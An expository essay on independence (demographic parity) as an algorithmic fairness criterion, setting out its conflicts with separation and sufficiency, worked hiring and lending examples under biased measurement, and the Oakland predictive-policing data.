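# Independence as a fairness criterion: when decisions should not vary with group membership

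## What independence requires and how it differs from other fairness tests

Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, bail or a visit from an inspector. Much of the research on algorithmic fairness consists of statistical tests that compare these decisions across groups. The groups are defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that many people think should not affect the decision. Independence, also known as demographic parity or statistical parity, is the simplest of these tests. It requires decisions to have the same distribution in every group, so an employer who interviews one in five male applicants must also interview one in five female applicants.

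Independence does not depend on whether the people chosen were qualified or, in lending, whether they later repaid. Some writers defend it as a remedy for records that understate one group's abilities or for circumstances that held the group back. Others object that it makes a decision maker pass over good candidates in one group and accept weaker ones in another. Which side is right depends on the case and is hard to judge without exact definitions.

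### The definition and its variants

Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision and A for the protected attribute. For a yes-or-no decision, independence requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

for every pair of groups a and b. Each side of the equation is a selection rate, the share of a group that receives the decision.

Independence is easy to use because its formula does not include actual outcomes. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) point out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that an auditor can check it without knowing who would have repaid a loan, information that is often missing. They also show that independence is equivalent to proportional representation. If a group makes up a quarter of the population, selection rates are equal exactly when it makes up a quarter of the people selected. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights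 asks for this check where officials use profiles to pick people for closer investigation.

Many models produce a score, and the decision then depends on where someone sets the cut-off. For a score R and group membership A, independence is the condition R ⊥ A, meaning that knowing a person's score does not help predict their group. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) express this as the requirement that the share of people who score above the cut-off be the same in both groups at every possible cut-off. They prove that when a score can take infinitely many values, checking any finite number of cut-offs is not enough to certify independence.

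Equal average scores are a much weaker condition than independence. Suppose two groups both average 50 points, but scores run from 40 to 60 in the first and from 20 to 80 in the second. A lender with a cutoff of 65 would approve only people from the second group, and a lender with a cutoff of 35 would reject only people from that same group. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, call equality of averages "weak" parity and equality of whole distributions "strong" parity. In the linear models they study, the departure from strong parity is the sum of one part for differences in the groups' averages and another for differences in the spread of their scores. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, mention an intermediate version that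 equalises only the average and the variance.

Exactly equal selection rates are rare in practice, so most users allow some tolerance. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, count a decision as fair to within δ if the selection rates differ by no more than δ. A tolerance can also limit the ratio of the rates, as the American four-fifths rule for hiring does. The choice between difference and ratio matters when selection is rare, because rates of 2% and 4% differ by only two percentage points, yet members of one group are twice as likely to be selected.

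A further variant compares only people who are alike in some legitimate feature W, such as education. Selection rates must then match among people with the same value of W:

P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A = b).

*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) lists conditional statistical parity as a relaxation of independence. It requires equal selection rates only among people who share some attribute, such as a qualification, and this can weaken the original criterion a great deal. Suppose a company hires 40% of applicants with a degree and nobody without one. If half of one group and a fifth of the other have degrees, the overall selection rates are 20% and 8%, but the rates among graduates are identical. Whether the company should be faulted for the overall gap depends on whether the job needs a degree. An employer who wanted to keep a group out could demand a qualification that the group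 tends to lack and still pass a test that holds this qualification fixed.

### Why deleting the group attribute does not produce independence

Removing race or sex from a model's inputs does not guarantee independence, which is a property of the model's decisions. Those decisions can still vary with race or sex because the remaining data usually carry much of the same information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples from lending. Sometimes one feature is enough to reveal the group. In other cases, many features are each only faintly related to the group but reveal it together. For example, a long browsing history can reveal a person's sex even though no single website does.

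In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested language models that screen résumés. They made 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés, set in Singapore. The variants pointed to four ethnicities and two genders through details that ordinary anonymisation leaves in, such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. Languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped to infer gender. Tan and colleagues conclude that such details can materially affect who gets through automated screening.

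Deleting group membership from the data also makes independence harder to check and achieve. Without a record of it, nobody can compute selection rates by group, and some methods for equalising those rates need the attribute as an input.

### Separation and sufficiency

Two other tests bring in the actual outcome Y, for example whether an applicant was qualified or a borrower repaid.

Separation, written R ⊥ A | Y, means that among people with the same actual outcome Y, the score or decision R does not depend on group A. For a yes-or-no decision, every group must have the same true positive rate (the share of qualified people whom the decision maker selects) and the same false positive rate (the share of unqualified people selected).

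Sufficiency requires that, among people with the same score or decision R, the actual outcome Y does not depend on group A (Y ⊥ A | R). If 80% of the men a bank approves repay their loans, then 80% of the women it approves must repay too. Among rejected applicants, the share who would have repaid must also be the same for men and women.

The best-known dispute in the field was over whether a risk score should satisfy separation or sufficiency. The score was COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who had not reoffended, COMPAS had marked Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, which violates separation. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score satisfied sufficiency because defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever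 their race. COMPAS does not use race as an input, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes, so the case also shows that deleting race from the inputs does not guarantee separation.

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) associates independence and separation with the standpoint of the person being assessed, who wants to know her chances, and sufficiency with that of the decision maker, who wants to know what a score predicts. Some philosophers would keep only one of the tests. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) defends the view that a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictive values are equal across groups, and treats distributive justice separately. On such a view, unequal selection rates would not by themselves make a procedure unfair, though they might still affect whether the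 result is just.

### One example, three tests

Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in the first and 30 in the second. These shares are the groups' base rates. A perfect selector picks only the 80 qualified applicants. An employer who wants equal selection rates might instead pick 40 from each group. Even if she does so as accurately as possible, she rejects 10 qualified people in the first group and accepts 10 unqualified people in the second.

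| | Perfect selector, group 1 | Perfect selector, group 2 | 40 from each, group 1 | 40 from each, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Qualified share of those selected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Qualified share of those rejected | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

The perfect selector passes separation and sufficiency but fails independence, while the employer who picks 40 from each group passes only independence.

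Any common figure from 30 to 50, including 40, leads to at least 20 mistakes, and any figure outside that range leads to more. Within the range, the employer can choose whom the mistakes affect. Picking 30 from each group means rejecting 20 qualified people in the first group, while picking 50 from each means hiring 20 unqualified people in the second.

Moritz Hardt and colleagues, whose work Baer and colleagues discuss, object that even a perfect prediction can fail independence. They also object that the test does not detect careless selection. An employer could pick 40 qualified people from the first group and draw 40 names at random from the second, of whom about 12 would be qualified, and her selection rates would still be equal. The objection about carelessness is hard to answer because it holds even when base rates are the same. The objection about perfect prediction depends on the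 figures 50 and 30 being correct, which the example simply stipulates.

### Why the tests conflict

The clash in the example is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. The people selected are some of the qualified members plus some of the unqualified ones, so the group's selection rate q is

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Separation makes TPR and FPR the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's then leaves

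q₁ − q₂ = (p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR).

Independence requires two groups to have equal selection rates. If the groups also have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), this is possible only when their base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the decision maker selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so her decisions carry no more information about the outcome than a lottery would.

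Bargh and colleagues plot this with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. If both groups have the same selection rate q*, the possible results for a group with base rate p lie on the line TPR = (1 − 1/p) × FPR + q*/p, which falls more steeply when p is lower. Separation requires both groups to be at the same point. Lines with different slopes meet only once, and these meet at (q*, q*), on the diagonal where TPR equals FPR. For the two groups of applicants and a selection rate of 40%, the lines are TPR = 0.8 − FPR and TPR = 1.33 − 2.33 × FPR, and they cross at (0.4, 0.4). At that point, an employer would select 20 of the 50 qualified people in the first group and 20 of the 50 unqualified people.

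Bargh and colleagues illustrate the choice between equal error rates and equal selection rates with an invented bank that screens mortgage applicants. A third of the experienced workers who apply would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the young ones. If the bank accepts 70% of those who would repay on time and 30% of those who would not in both groups, it accepts 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. If it instead accepts 30% of each group, still including 70% of those who would repay on time, it accepts 10% of the experienced workers who would not and 26% of the young ones who would not. The bank would fail an audit of selection rates alone in the first case and pass it in the second, but the audit would not measure errors in either case.

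The proof applies only to yes-or-no outcomes. When the outcome can take three or more values, independence and separation can sometimes hold together even though the groups differ. Independence and sufficiency cannot, however many values the outcome takes. Suppose an employer selects 40 people from each group, and the qualified share is the same in both groups among those selected and also among those rejected. Both groups would then have the same number of qualified people, but in this example they don't. Matsui Smola and Smola prove the general result for scores, and also that only a perfect score can satisfy both separation and sufficiency when base rates differ. Approximate versions of the criteria can still hold together, but the further apart the base rates are, the more fairness must be given up to keep the same predictive power.

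### How decision makers enforce independence

*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) sorts the methods by whether they act before, during or after training.

Before training, a developer can transform the features so that they have the same joint distribution in every group. Any model built on them then satisfies independence. By the arithmetic above, when base rates differ this rules out sufficiency, and also separation for any useful prediction of a yes-or-no outcome, as *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) explains. Milder adjustments reduce a feature's connection with the group without guaranteeing equal selection rates. Sharma gives an example from lending, where the length of a credit history can reveal a person's age. Capping its value hides who is old but keeps some of the information about risk.

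During training, the developer can penalise differences in selection rates between groups and let the algorithm search for the most accurate model that keeps those differences within a set tolerance. This can preserve more accuracy than altering the data for every later use, but it requires access to the training process.

After training, one can keep the scores and give each group its own cut-off. Sharma and colleagues explain that this is attractive because the most accurate decision rule within a given tolerance has this form. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule selects anyone whose probability of a good outcome is at least one half. With the constraint, the cut-off rises for one group and falls for the other, and the smaller group's moves further. If that group is a quarter of the population, its cut-off might drop to 0.2 while the majority's rises to 0.6. The drawback is that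 two people with the same probability of success can get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

Independence can be enforced partially. Tierny and colleagues use the result that the best partly fair prediction is a weighted average of the most accurate prediction and the best fully fair one. Giving the two equal weight leaves a quarter of the original disparity on their measure.

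Independence is difficult to apply in practice because lenders seldom know their applicants' race and often estimate it from surnames and addresses. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives examples in which a prediction is independent of the estimated group but still depends on the actual one.

### Where group differences come from

The equations treat a gap in base rates as given. Whether anyone should correct for it depends on how it arose. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) distinguishes four stages at which groups can differ. Potential is what people are born able to become. Realised ability is how good they are at the relevant task when someone decides about them. Measurement is the record of that ability, such as a CV or a test score. The last stage is the decision, which can be based only on that record.

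Life's bias arises between potential and realised ability, when different circumstances lead groups with equal potential to develop different abilities or needs. For example, two groups may have the same average talent for selling, but the poorer group ends up less skilled because its members have to take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships. Measurement bias arises between realised ability and measurement, when the error in recording a quantity is systematically larger, or runs in a different direction, for one group. A test that takes five points off only one group's scores is biased in this sense, whereas taking five points off everybody's scores makes it inaccurate but not biased. Plain discrimination can occur between measurement and decision, when the decision maker treats equal records unequally.

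Measurement bias gives the most direct argument for independence, since it makes groups look more different than they are. Life's bias is more contentious because it may be just or unjust. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of parents who advantage their children by reading them bedtime stories. Some philosophers hold that this is never unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. Luck egalitarians disagree because they think inequalities are unjust when people are not responsible for them.

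Any of these routes could have produced the figures of 50 and 30 in the example. The test may have missed 20 qualified people in the second group, in which case the selector who looked perfect only reproduced the test's errors. Or the figures may be accurate, either because the second group went to worse schools or for reasons that involve no wrong to anyone. The recorded selection rates and error rates would be the same each time. The cases that follow differ in how the gap between groups arose, and each raises the question of which group differences a decision may rightly reflect.

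## Choosing job applicants when the measurements are biased

A company that hires salespeople wants to know how well each applicant can sell. It cannot see this directly, so it judges by CVs, interviews and test results. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, divide such decisions into three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities the company would use if it had full access to them, such as an applicant's current knowledge of the job. The observed space contains the information the company has, such as years of experience. The decision space contains the outcomes. Hertweck and colleagues use the same hiring case. Their stages of ability, measurement and decision correspond to these three spaces, and they add potential as an earlier stage.

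Nobody can observe the construct space, so anyone who calls a hiring procedure fair relies on some assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues complain that researchers usually leave this assumption unstated.

### Two assumptions about the applicants

Under the assumption "What You See Is What You Get", the records are a good guide to ability, so two people differ on paper about as much as they differ in ability. Friedler and colleagues allow for a small error, which they suggest is about 0.01 in practice. An employer who makes this assumption will treat a gap between men's and women's test scores as a gap in ability.

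Under the assumption "We're All Equal", the groups have almost the same distribution of ability. Individuals can differ, but good salespeople are about as common among women as among men. If the records show a large gap between the groups, the employer must conclude that the measurements are faulty. As an example of faulty measurement, Friedler and colleagues cite research that found some verbal questions on the SAT, the American college admissions test, worked differently for African-American candidates.

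The two assumptions, that the records are accurate and that the groups are equal, can both be true. But if the records show a large gap between the groups, at least one assumption is false.

Each assumption supports a different way of deciding. If the records are accurate, an employer who treats people with similar records similarly also treats people with similar abilities similarly, which is what Friedler and colleagues mean by fairness. Yes-or-no decisions can't achieve this perfectly, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. If the groups are equal, an employer who gives them the same distribution of decisions avoids what Friedler and colleagues call discrimination. By this they mean that the process leading from ability to decision distorts the differences between groups much more than the differences within them. They prove this without assuming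 anything about how the records came about, so the result holds however biased the measurement is.

"We're All Equal" has a second reading. An employer might accept that the groups differ in ability today but hold that she should ignore the difference because it comes from things outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of their local school. Friedler and colleagues treat the two readings as one assumption because the mathematics is the same, but Hertweck and colleagues distinguish equality in actual ability from equality in potential at birth. The employer can equalise selection rates without hiring anyone less able if the groups are equal in ability, but she may have to hire people who are worse at the job if the groups are equal only in potential.

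### The rule and its two conditions

Hertweck and colleagues take Friedler and colleagues' argument to imply that independence should be used if and only if measurement is biased and the groups are equal in actual ability.

Independence corrects for biased measurement only if the groups are equally able. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women can do the job, but a biased test identifies only 30 of the women. An employer who trusts the test misses 10 able women. If she insists on equal selection rates, she does no better, even if she knows exactly who is able. Taking 40 from each group means rejecting 10 able men, and taking 50 from each means hiring 10 women who cannot do the job. Independence here corrects for more than the bias in the test. Friedler and colleagues say that in such a case independence discriminates against the group that actually performs better.

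If the measurements are not biased, independence is unnecessary but does little harm as long as the groups are equal. An employer who picks the best people from accurate records will then select about the same share of each group anyway. Requiring independence could still cause a few mistakes in a small pool of applicants, where one group may happen to be stronger even though the groups are equal in general. The harm is serious when the records are accurate and the groups are unequal, as in the earlier example with 50 and 30 qualified applicants, where equal selection rates led to at least 20 mistakes.

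The case for independence therefore depends mostly on whether the employer is right that the groups are equal. If she is, independence is either useful or close to harmless, provided she can tell who the able people are. If the groups in fact differ, independence causes mistakes of its own.

### Why biased measurement gives applicants a complaint

Friedler and colleagues define fairness by distances between individuals and discrimination by distances between groups. Hertweck and colleagues point out that a result about these distances does not show what an employer owes anybody, although the words "fairness" and "discrimination" suggest that it does. They supply the missing moral argument.

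Hertweck and colleagues mainly argue that it is unfair to disadvantage people for something they are not responsible for, and applicants have no control over errors in how others measure them. They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns. Suppose lenders let men pay late but hold women to the agreed dates. Women who are just as good at repaying then end up with worse credit histories, and a bank that relies on those histories disadvantages them because of the lenders' favouritism.

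Another argument is based on merit. On the conventional view, merit depends on what people do, so two people who contribute equally deserve equal treatment. If one of them gets the job because a biased record makes her look better, she did not deserve it more than the other did.

Both arguments apply to any error that keeps somebody from getting a job, including an accidental one. A man whose interviewer mixed up two files is not responsible for that either. Measurement bias differs from such accidents because it repeatedly affects the same group, so a correction aimed at that group may reach the people the bias harmed. Whether it does depends on the kind of error.

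### From biased measurement to unjust circumstances

The responsibility argument does not stop at measurement. In Binns's example, women might also have worse credit histories because they are more often single parents and really do find it harder to repay. The records would then be accurate. But people are no more responsible for the circumstances in which they grow up and live than for errors in their files. If that is a reason to correct for measurement bias, it seems to be a reason to correct for life's bias too. (The merit argument does not carry over, because life's bias changes what people actually do.)

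Hertweck and colleagues therefore consider a broader rule, on which independence is right whenever groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or life's bias. They reject it as too broad because some life's bias may be just. Their extended rule is to use independence if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias. This rule would cover the applicants who did odd jobs while richer people of equal talent did unpaid internships. Hertweck and colleagues present it as the most plausible version of the argument, but reject it as a general rule because of two counterexamples.

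The extended rule also has a weakness: it replaces equal ability with equal potential, even where the problem is measurement bias. Suppose two groups have equal potential, but 50 people in one and 40 in the other become able salespeople, for reasons that involve no injustice. A biased test then identifies all 50 in the first group but only 30 in the second. The extended rule requires equal selection rates because potential is equal and measurement is biased. Yet the bias accounts for only 10 of the recorded gap of 20, and nobody has a complaint about the other 10. The original rule would not recommend independence here. The moral argument seems to support an intermediate outcome, a gap of 10.

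Theories of justice differ on which forms of life's bias are unjust. Luck egalitarians consider an inequality unjust if people are not responsible for it and institutions could have prevented or redressed it. This includes inequalities in natural talent, since nobody earns the talents they are born with. The political philosopher John Rawls held that inequalities reflecting differences in native endowment and motivation can be just, provided that the social class people are born into does not influence the result and that institutions give the worst-off the best prospects they could have.

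If two applicants come from similar homes, but one was born with a quicker mind and became the better salesperson, a luck egalitarian sees an undeserved advantage that the government should try to offset. Rawls could accept the advantage if letting talented people earn more raises output and the poorest benefit most. But the extended rule applies only to groups with equal potential, so differences in natural talent cannot explain the gap between them. The two theories agree in the internship case because the cause is family money. Hertweck and colleagues add that present-day American society is very unjust by the standards of both theories.

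The theories are more likely to disagree about choices and motivation. Suppose members of one group take sales courses less often because fewer of them want to sell. A luck egalitarian accepts inequalities that come from choices for which people are fully responsible. But Hertweck and colleagues question whether such choices can ever explain a gap between groups of equal potential. If one group makes a choice more often, something must have caused the pattern, and the group's members are not responsible for that cause.

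Hertweck and colleagues offer two replies. The first is that other theories permit some group differences, such as those due to parents reading bedtime stories. The second is that life's bias can be just even for a luck egalitarian, as when a health service spends more on a population with a high rate of some genetic disease. The second reply works only because the groups in its example differ in potential, so it does not help with the cases the extended rule covers. For a luck egalitarian, then, the word "unjust" may exclude very little, and the extended rule comes close to the broader one.

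Correcting for measurement bias also gets the employer better salespeople, so it serves her interests while addressing the applicants' complaint. If she corrects for life's bias instead, she may get worse salespeople, and she has to bear part of the burden of an injustice that others committed.

### Two errors, one of which independence repairs

Even when measurements are biased and the groups are equal in ability, independence may or may not help the right people. Two examples show what this depends on.

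Suppose a company wants everyone whose ability is at least 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, and half of each group reaches that level. Its test measures the first group correctly but takes 10 points off everyone in the second. With a cut-off of 60 for all, the company accepts only those members of the second group whose true ability is at least 70. If it lowers their cut-off to 50, it selects exactly the right people. (Federal law in the United States forbids employers to set different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.)

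The company can find this cut-off without knowing the size of the error. Since half of the first group passes, it accepts the top-scoring half of the second. The error does not change the order of candidates within the group, so the top-scoring half is also the strongest half. The error can vary between candidates, as long as it never makes a weaker candidate score higher than a stronger one from the same group.

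Equal ability is essential here too. If the second group's true abilities were 5 points lower throughout and the test understated them by another 10, equal selection rates would require a cut-off 15 points lower, and the company would accept people with an ability of only 55. An employer who knew the error was 10 points could add them back without assuming anything about the groups. Independence is useful when the employer does not know the size of the error but has good reason to think the groups are equal in ability.

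Suppose instead that each group of 100 has 50 qualified members and the company has only a record of who is qualified. The record is correct for the first group, but in the second it wrongly lists 20 of the qualified people, chosen at random, as unqualified. If the company follows the record, it selects 50 people from the first group and 30 from the second. Its only mistakes are rejecting 20 qualified people in the second group.

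To equalise the rates, the company must select 20 more people from the second group, all from the 70 whom the record lists as unqualified. Of those 70, 20 are in fact qualified, so selecting 20 at random will add, on average, 20 × 20/70 ≈ 5.7 qualified people and 14.3 unqualified ones. The company will still reject 14.3 qualified people, so total errors rise from 20 to 28.6. Lowering the first group's selections to 30 would be worse, because the company would then reject 20 qualified people in each group.

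Hiring an extra person reduces the number of mistakes only if that person is more likely than not to be qualified. In this example the chance is 29%. If the company could interview the 70 people again and choose 20 extra hires of whom 12 were qualified, errors would fall from 20 to 16. With the shifted test, everyone the company added was qualified.

Qualified members of the second group now have a 71% chance of being hired instead of 60%. Someone who cares mainly about those people might judge the result by that improvement rather than by the number of mistakes, and accept the extra unqualified hires. But the arguments from responsibility and merit are about individuals, and the 14 or so qualified people who still miss out have the same complaint as before. It doesn't help them that the company hired unqualified members of their group. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024)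 makes the same point more generally. To undo errors in recorded outcomes, a correction has to change the records of the right people, and one that only balances the totals can lead even further from the truth.

### Training a model on biased hiring records

A company that trains a model on past decisions has an advantage over one that has only a faulty record of each applicant. The model learns from many people with similar features, so random errors in their records can partly cancel out.

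Suppose the 50 qualified people in the second group are exactly those who took a sales course. A biased manager recorded 30 of them as qualified and 20 as unqualified. From these records, the model estimates a 60% chance of being recorded as qualified for people who took the course and 0% for those who didn't. If it accepts anyone with a chance of at least 50%, it accepts all 50 qualified people, so the manager's errors don't affect its decisions even without a fairness constraint.

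If the manager had recorded only 20 of the 50 as qualified, the figure would be 40% and the model would reject the whole group. If selection rates must be equal, however, the model has to accept as many people from the second group as from the first. It accepts the 50 qualified people in the first group, where the records are correct, so it must also accept 50 from the second. The best available are the 50 with the course, so requiring independence prevents all 50 mistakes.

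*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) examines when a fairness constraint can recover the best classifier from biased data, meaning the one that would make the fewest errors on correct data. The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The best classifier must accept the same share of both groups and have the same error rate, η, in each, with its errors spread evenly. This implies that the groups have equal base rates, so "We're All Equal" is part of the set-up. The proofs also assume that the first group's data are correct and that there is enough data to ignore chance variation.

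The second group's data can have two kinds of error. Qualified people may be missing, with each staying in the data only with probability β, or a biased manager may label each qualified person as unqualified with probability ν. In both cases the error is equally likely for every qualified member of the group, whatever their other features.

Such errors can lead an ordinary learning algorithm to reject everyone in a group, including the qualified members. Suppose that among 90 promising members of the second group, 60 are qualified and 30 are not. If only a third of the qualified ones remain in the data, the data contain 20 qualified people and 30 unqualified ones. The algorithm then rejects all of them, because that produces 20 apparent errors instead of the 30 it would make by accepting them.

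Blum and Stangl's main result concerns equal opportunity, the requirement that true positive rates be equal, which is one half of separation. It works because the bias strikes qualified people regardless of their features. The best classifier therefore still accepts the same share of the people whom the data show as qualified, and passes the test even on biased data. A model that rejected the whole second group would have to reject the whole first group too, which would cause a great many visible errors there. When the only problem is missing people, and the second group makes up a share r of the population, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

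(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

This always holds if the second group is a minority and η is below one third. When both kinds of bias are present, it holds if the second group is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, however severe the bias.

Full separation also still works when people are missing from the data, but it fails when labels are wrong. If the manager labelled a qualified woman as unqualified and the model correctly accepts her, she counts as a false positive, so the best classifier appears to have a higher false positive rate for women.

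Another remedy is to give more weight to the qualified members of the second group until their share matches the first group's. This works for either kind of bias alone but can fail when they occur together. Suppose 30 of 120 people are qualified, but 60 of the 90 unqualified people are missing from the data and the manager has mislabelled 15 of the qualified ones. The data then contain 60 people, 15 of them labelled qualified. That is a quarter, the correct share, so nothing looks wrong even though half of the qualified people have the wrong label.

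Blum and Stangl judge independence inadequate for both kinds of bias. Their argument is convincing for missing people. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but half of the second group's qualified people are missing from the training data. Of every 100 people in the second group, 75 remain, and 25 of them are qualified. A perfect classifier accepts a third of the second group in the data and half of the first. It therefore fails independence on the training data, and any model that passes must make mistakes. Favier and colleagues prove a related result, that after this kind of bias even the truly fair model can show unequal rates on the biased data. The problem is measuring the rates on that data. Among the company's actual applicants, none of whom are missing, the perfect classifier would accept half of each group.

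For wrong labels their verdict is too harsh. Mislabelled people are still in the data, so the best classifier still accepts the same share of both groups and passes the test of independence. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give conditions under which independence recovers the best classifier. When nobody is missing, these come down to

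2rν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η.

If the best classifier makes no errors and the second group is at most half the population, this holds for any rate of mislabelling below 100%, as in the sales course example. Sharma and Deshpande also state their conditions for data with missing people. These conditions cannot be right if one measures selection rates in the incomplete data, because a classifier that breaks the constraint cannot be the best one that satisfies it.

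Sharma and Deshpande also extend the result on equal opportunity to cases where the classifier's error rate varies from person to person, and to models that can abstain when uncertain. They warn that such simple models of bias do not accurately represent biases with a long social history. The assumption that the error affects all qualified women equally is false, for example, if a manager marks women down mainly when they have children. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) presents a tool that lets developers examine such questions on data they have deliberately biased. One of its case studies tests Blum and Stangl's result by discarding qualified members of a minority group and applying separation.

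### Panels of biased judges

Many employers try to reduce bias by asking several people to judge each applicant. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) study the same idea for people who label data, such as those who mark online comments as toxic. They show that as the number of judges grows, the gap between groups in the majority's verdicts very quickly approaches the true gap, if enough of the judges are good. When good judges are right at least 75% of the time and the others may be wrong every time, more than two thirds of the judges must be good.

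A small panel whose members share a bias can do worse than a single judge. Suppose five interviewers each approve 60% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 20 percentage points, and their votes are otherwise independent. A majority vote then approves about 68% of men and 32% of women, a gap of about 37 points. Singer and colleagues describe majority voting in such cases as accumulating bias instead of filtering it out.

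Their remedy is an algorithm that adjusts the panel's verdicts until the groups' selection rates differ by no more than a chosen amount. They choose independence partly because it does not require the true answers, which nobody has. This makes independence easy to apply, but does not show that equal rates are correct. If the groups do differ, a large and reliable panel will report the difference accurately, and the adjustment will then remove a real difference.

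### When part of the gap is real

So far the groups have mostly been either equal or exactly as different as the records suggest. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, think neither is likely in practice, and work out what to do in the cases between them. They start from the principle that a model should not exaggerate the real gap between groups. They call this fault disparity amplification, and say it occurs when selection rates differ by more than the groups' true rates of qualification do.

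If the groups are equally qualified, any difference in selection rates amplifies the gap between them, so only independence prevents amplification. If the records are accurate, separation is enough to prevent it, and a perfect model satisfies separation. Separation doesn't guarantee this when the records are biased, because it is measured against the recorded outcomes rather than the true ones.

Yeom and Tschantz also show that if the groups' true rates of qualification differ by d, a model that satisfies independence can have an accuracy of at most 1 − d/2, averaged over the two groups. With rates of 50% and 30%, the limit is 90%, which matches the minimum of 20 mistakes among 200 applicants. They say that requiring equal rates for men and women would make a model that predicts physical strength close to useless.

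For the cases in between, they introduce a number α, the fraction of the recorded gap that is real. The employer should allow selection rates to differ by at most α times the recorded gap. Setting α to 0 gives independence. In the example where 50 men and 40 women could do the job but the test identified only 30 of the women, the recorded gap is 20 percentage points and the true gap is 10. So α is one half, and the rates may differ by up to 10 points. A perfect selector, who picks 50 men and 40 women, satisfies this rule but violates independence.

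Choosing the wrong α does harm in either direction. If the employer sets it too low, she limits her accuracy. For example, if the true α is one half and she insists on independence, she can be right about at most 95% of the applicants, or 190 out of 200. If she sets it too high, she may keep amplifying the gap and rejecting qualified women because of the test.

Even the right α constrains only the groups' overall selection rates. Yeom and Tschantz describe a model that is right about every member of one group and wrong about every member of the other. If half of each group is qualified, the model selects half of each and satisfies independence exactly. They would therefore use such tests to find problems, not as training targets. When a model fails a test, they recommend investigating why, because the cause may be a poor measure of the quality that matters, which equalizing the selection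 rates would not fix.

The hardest part is finding α, because it depends on abilities that nobody has observed. Recorded data can sometimes rule out the possibility that two groups have equal shares of qualified people. Favier and colleagues give an invented example in which 71% of the men are labelled qualified, including every man with a doctorate and none of those with only a bachelor's degree. Among the women, 27% are labelled qualified overall, and two thirds of those with doctorates are. If labelling errors depend only on a person's sex and true qualification, at least two thirds of all qualified women must be labelled correctly, because two thirds of the women with doctorates are labelled qualified. The true share of qualified women is therefore at most 27% ÷ 2/3, or about 41%. The men's pattern is possible only if their labels contain no errors, so their true share is 71%, and the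 two shares cannot be equal.

Most data are less informative. In a second invented example from Favier and colleagues, the records are compatible with any true share between one third and two thirds for each sex. The two shares could be equal or differ, and more records of the same kind would not show which. An employer would need evidence that does not depend on the biased measure, such as the later sales of people she hired despite low scores.

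## Predicting drug crime from arrest records in Oakland

Police records of drug crime can be checked for bias against independent evidence, which employers seldom have for their own records. Police record the drug offences they find, while the United States government surveys a sample of the public about their drug use. Differences between the two can reveal bias in the police records. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac made this comparison for Oakland, California. They also used Oakland's police records to simulate predictive policing, in which statistical models forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them.

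The decision here is to send extra patrols to an area, and a group's selection rate is the share of its members who live where those patrols go. The rule calls for independence when measurement is biased and the groups are equal in the underlying quantity. Oakland seems to meet both conditions.

### The simulation

Lum and Isaac began with the drug arrests Oakland's police made in 2010. Most were in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with largely poor and non-white populations. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

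Lum and Isaac estimated actual drug use in Oakland by combining a simulated population that matched the city's demographics with answers from the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health. They found roughly equal rates of drug use among Black people, white people and others, and fairly even rates across the city. Some areas had more users than others mainly because more people lived there.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) reused these data in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They compared two regions, which differed far more in recorded incidents than in estimated drug use. The region with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a region they picked at random had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. The estimates of daily drug use in the same regions were 3.69 and 2.36 incidents, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1.

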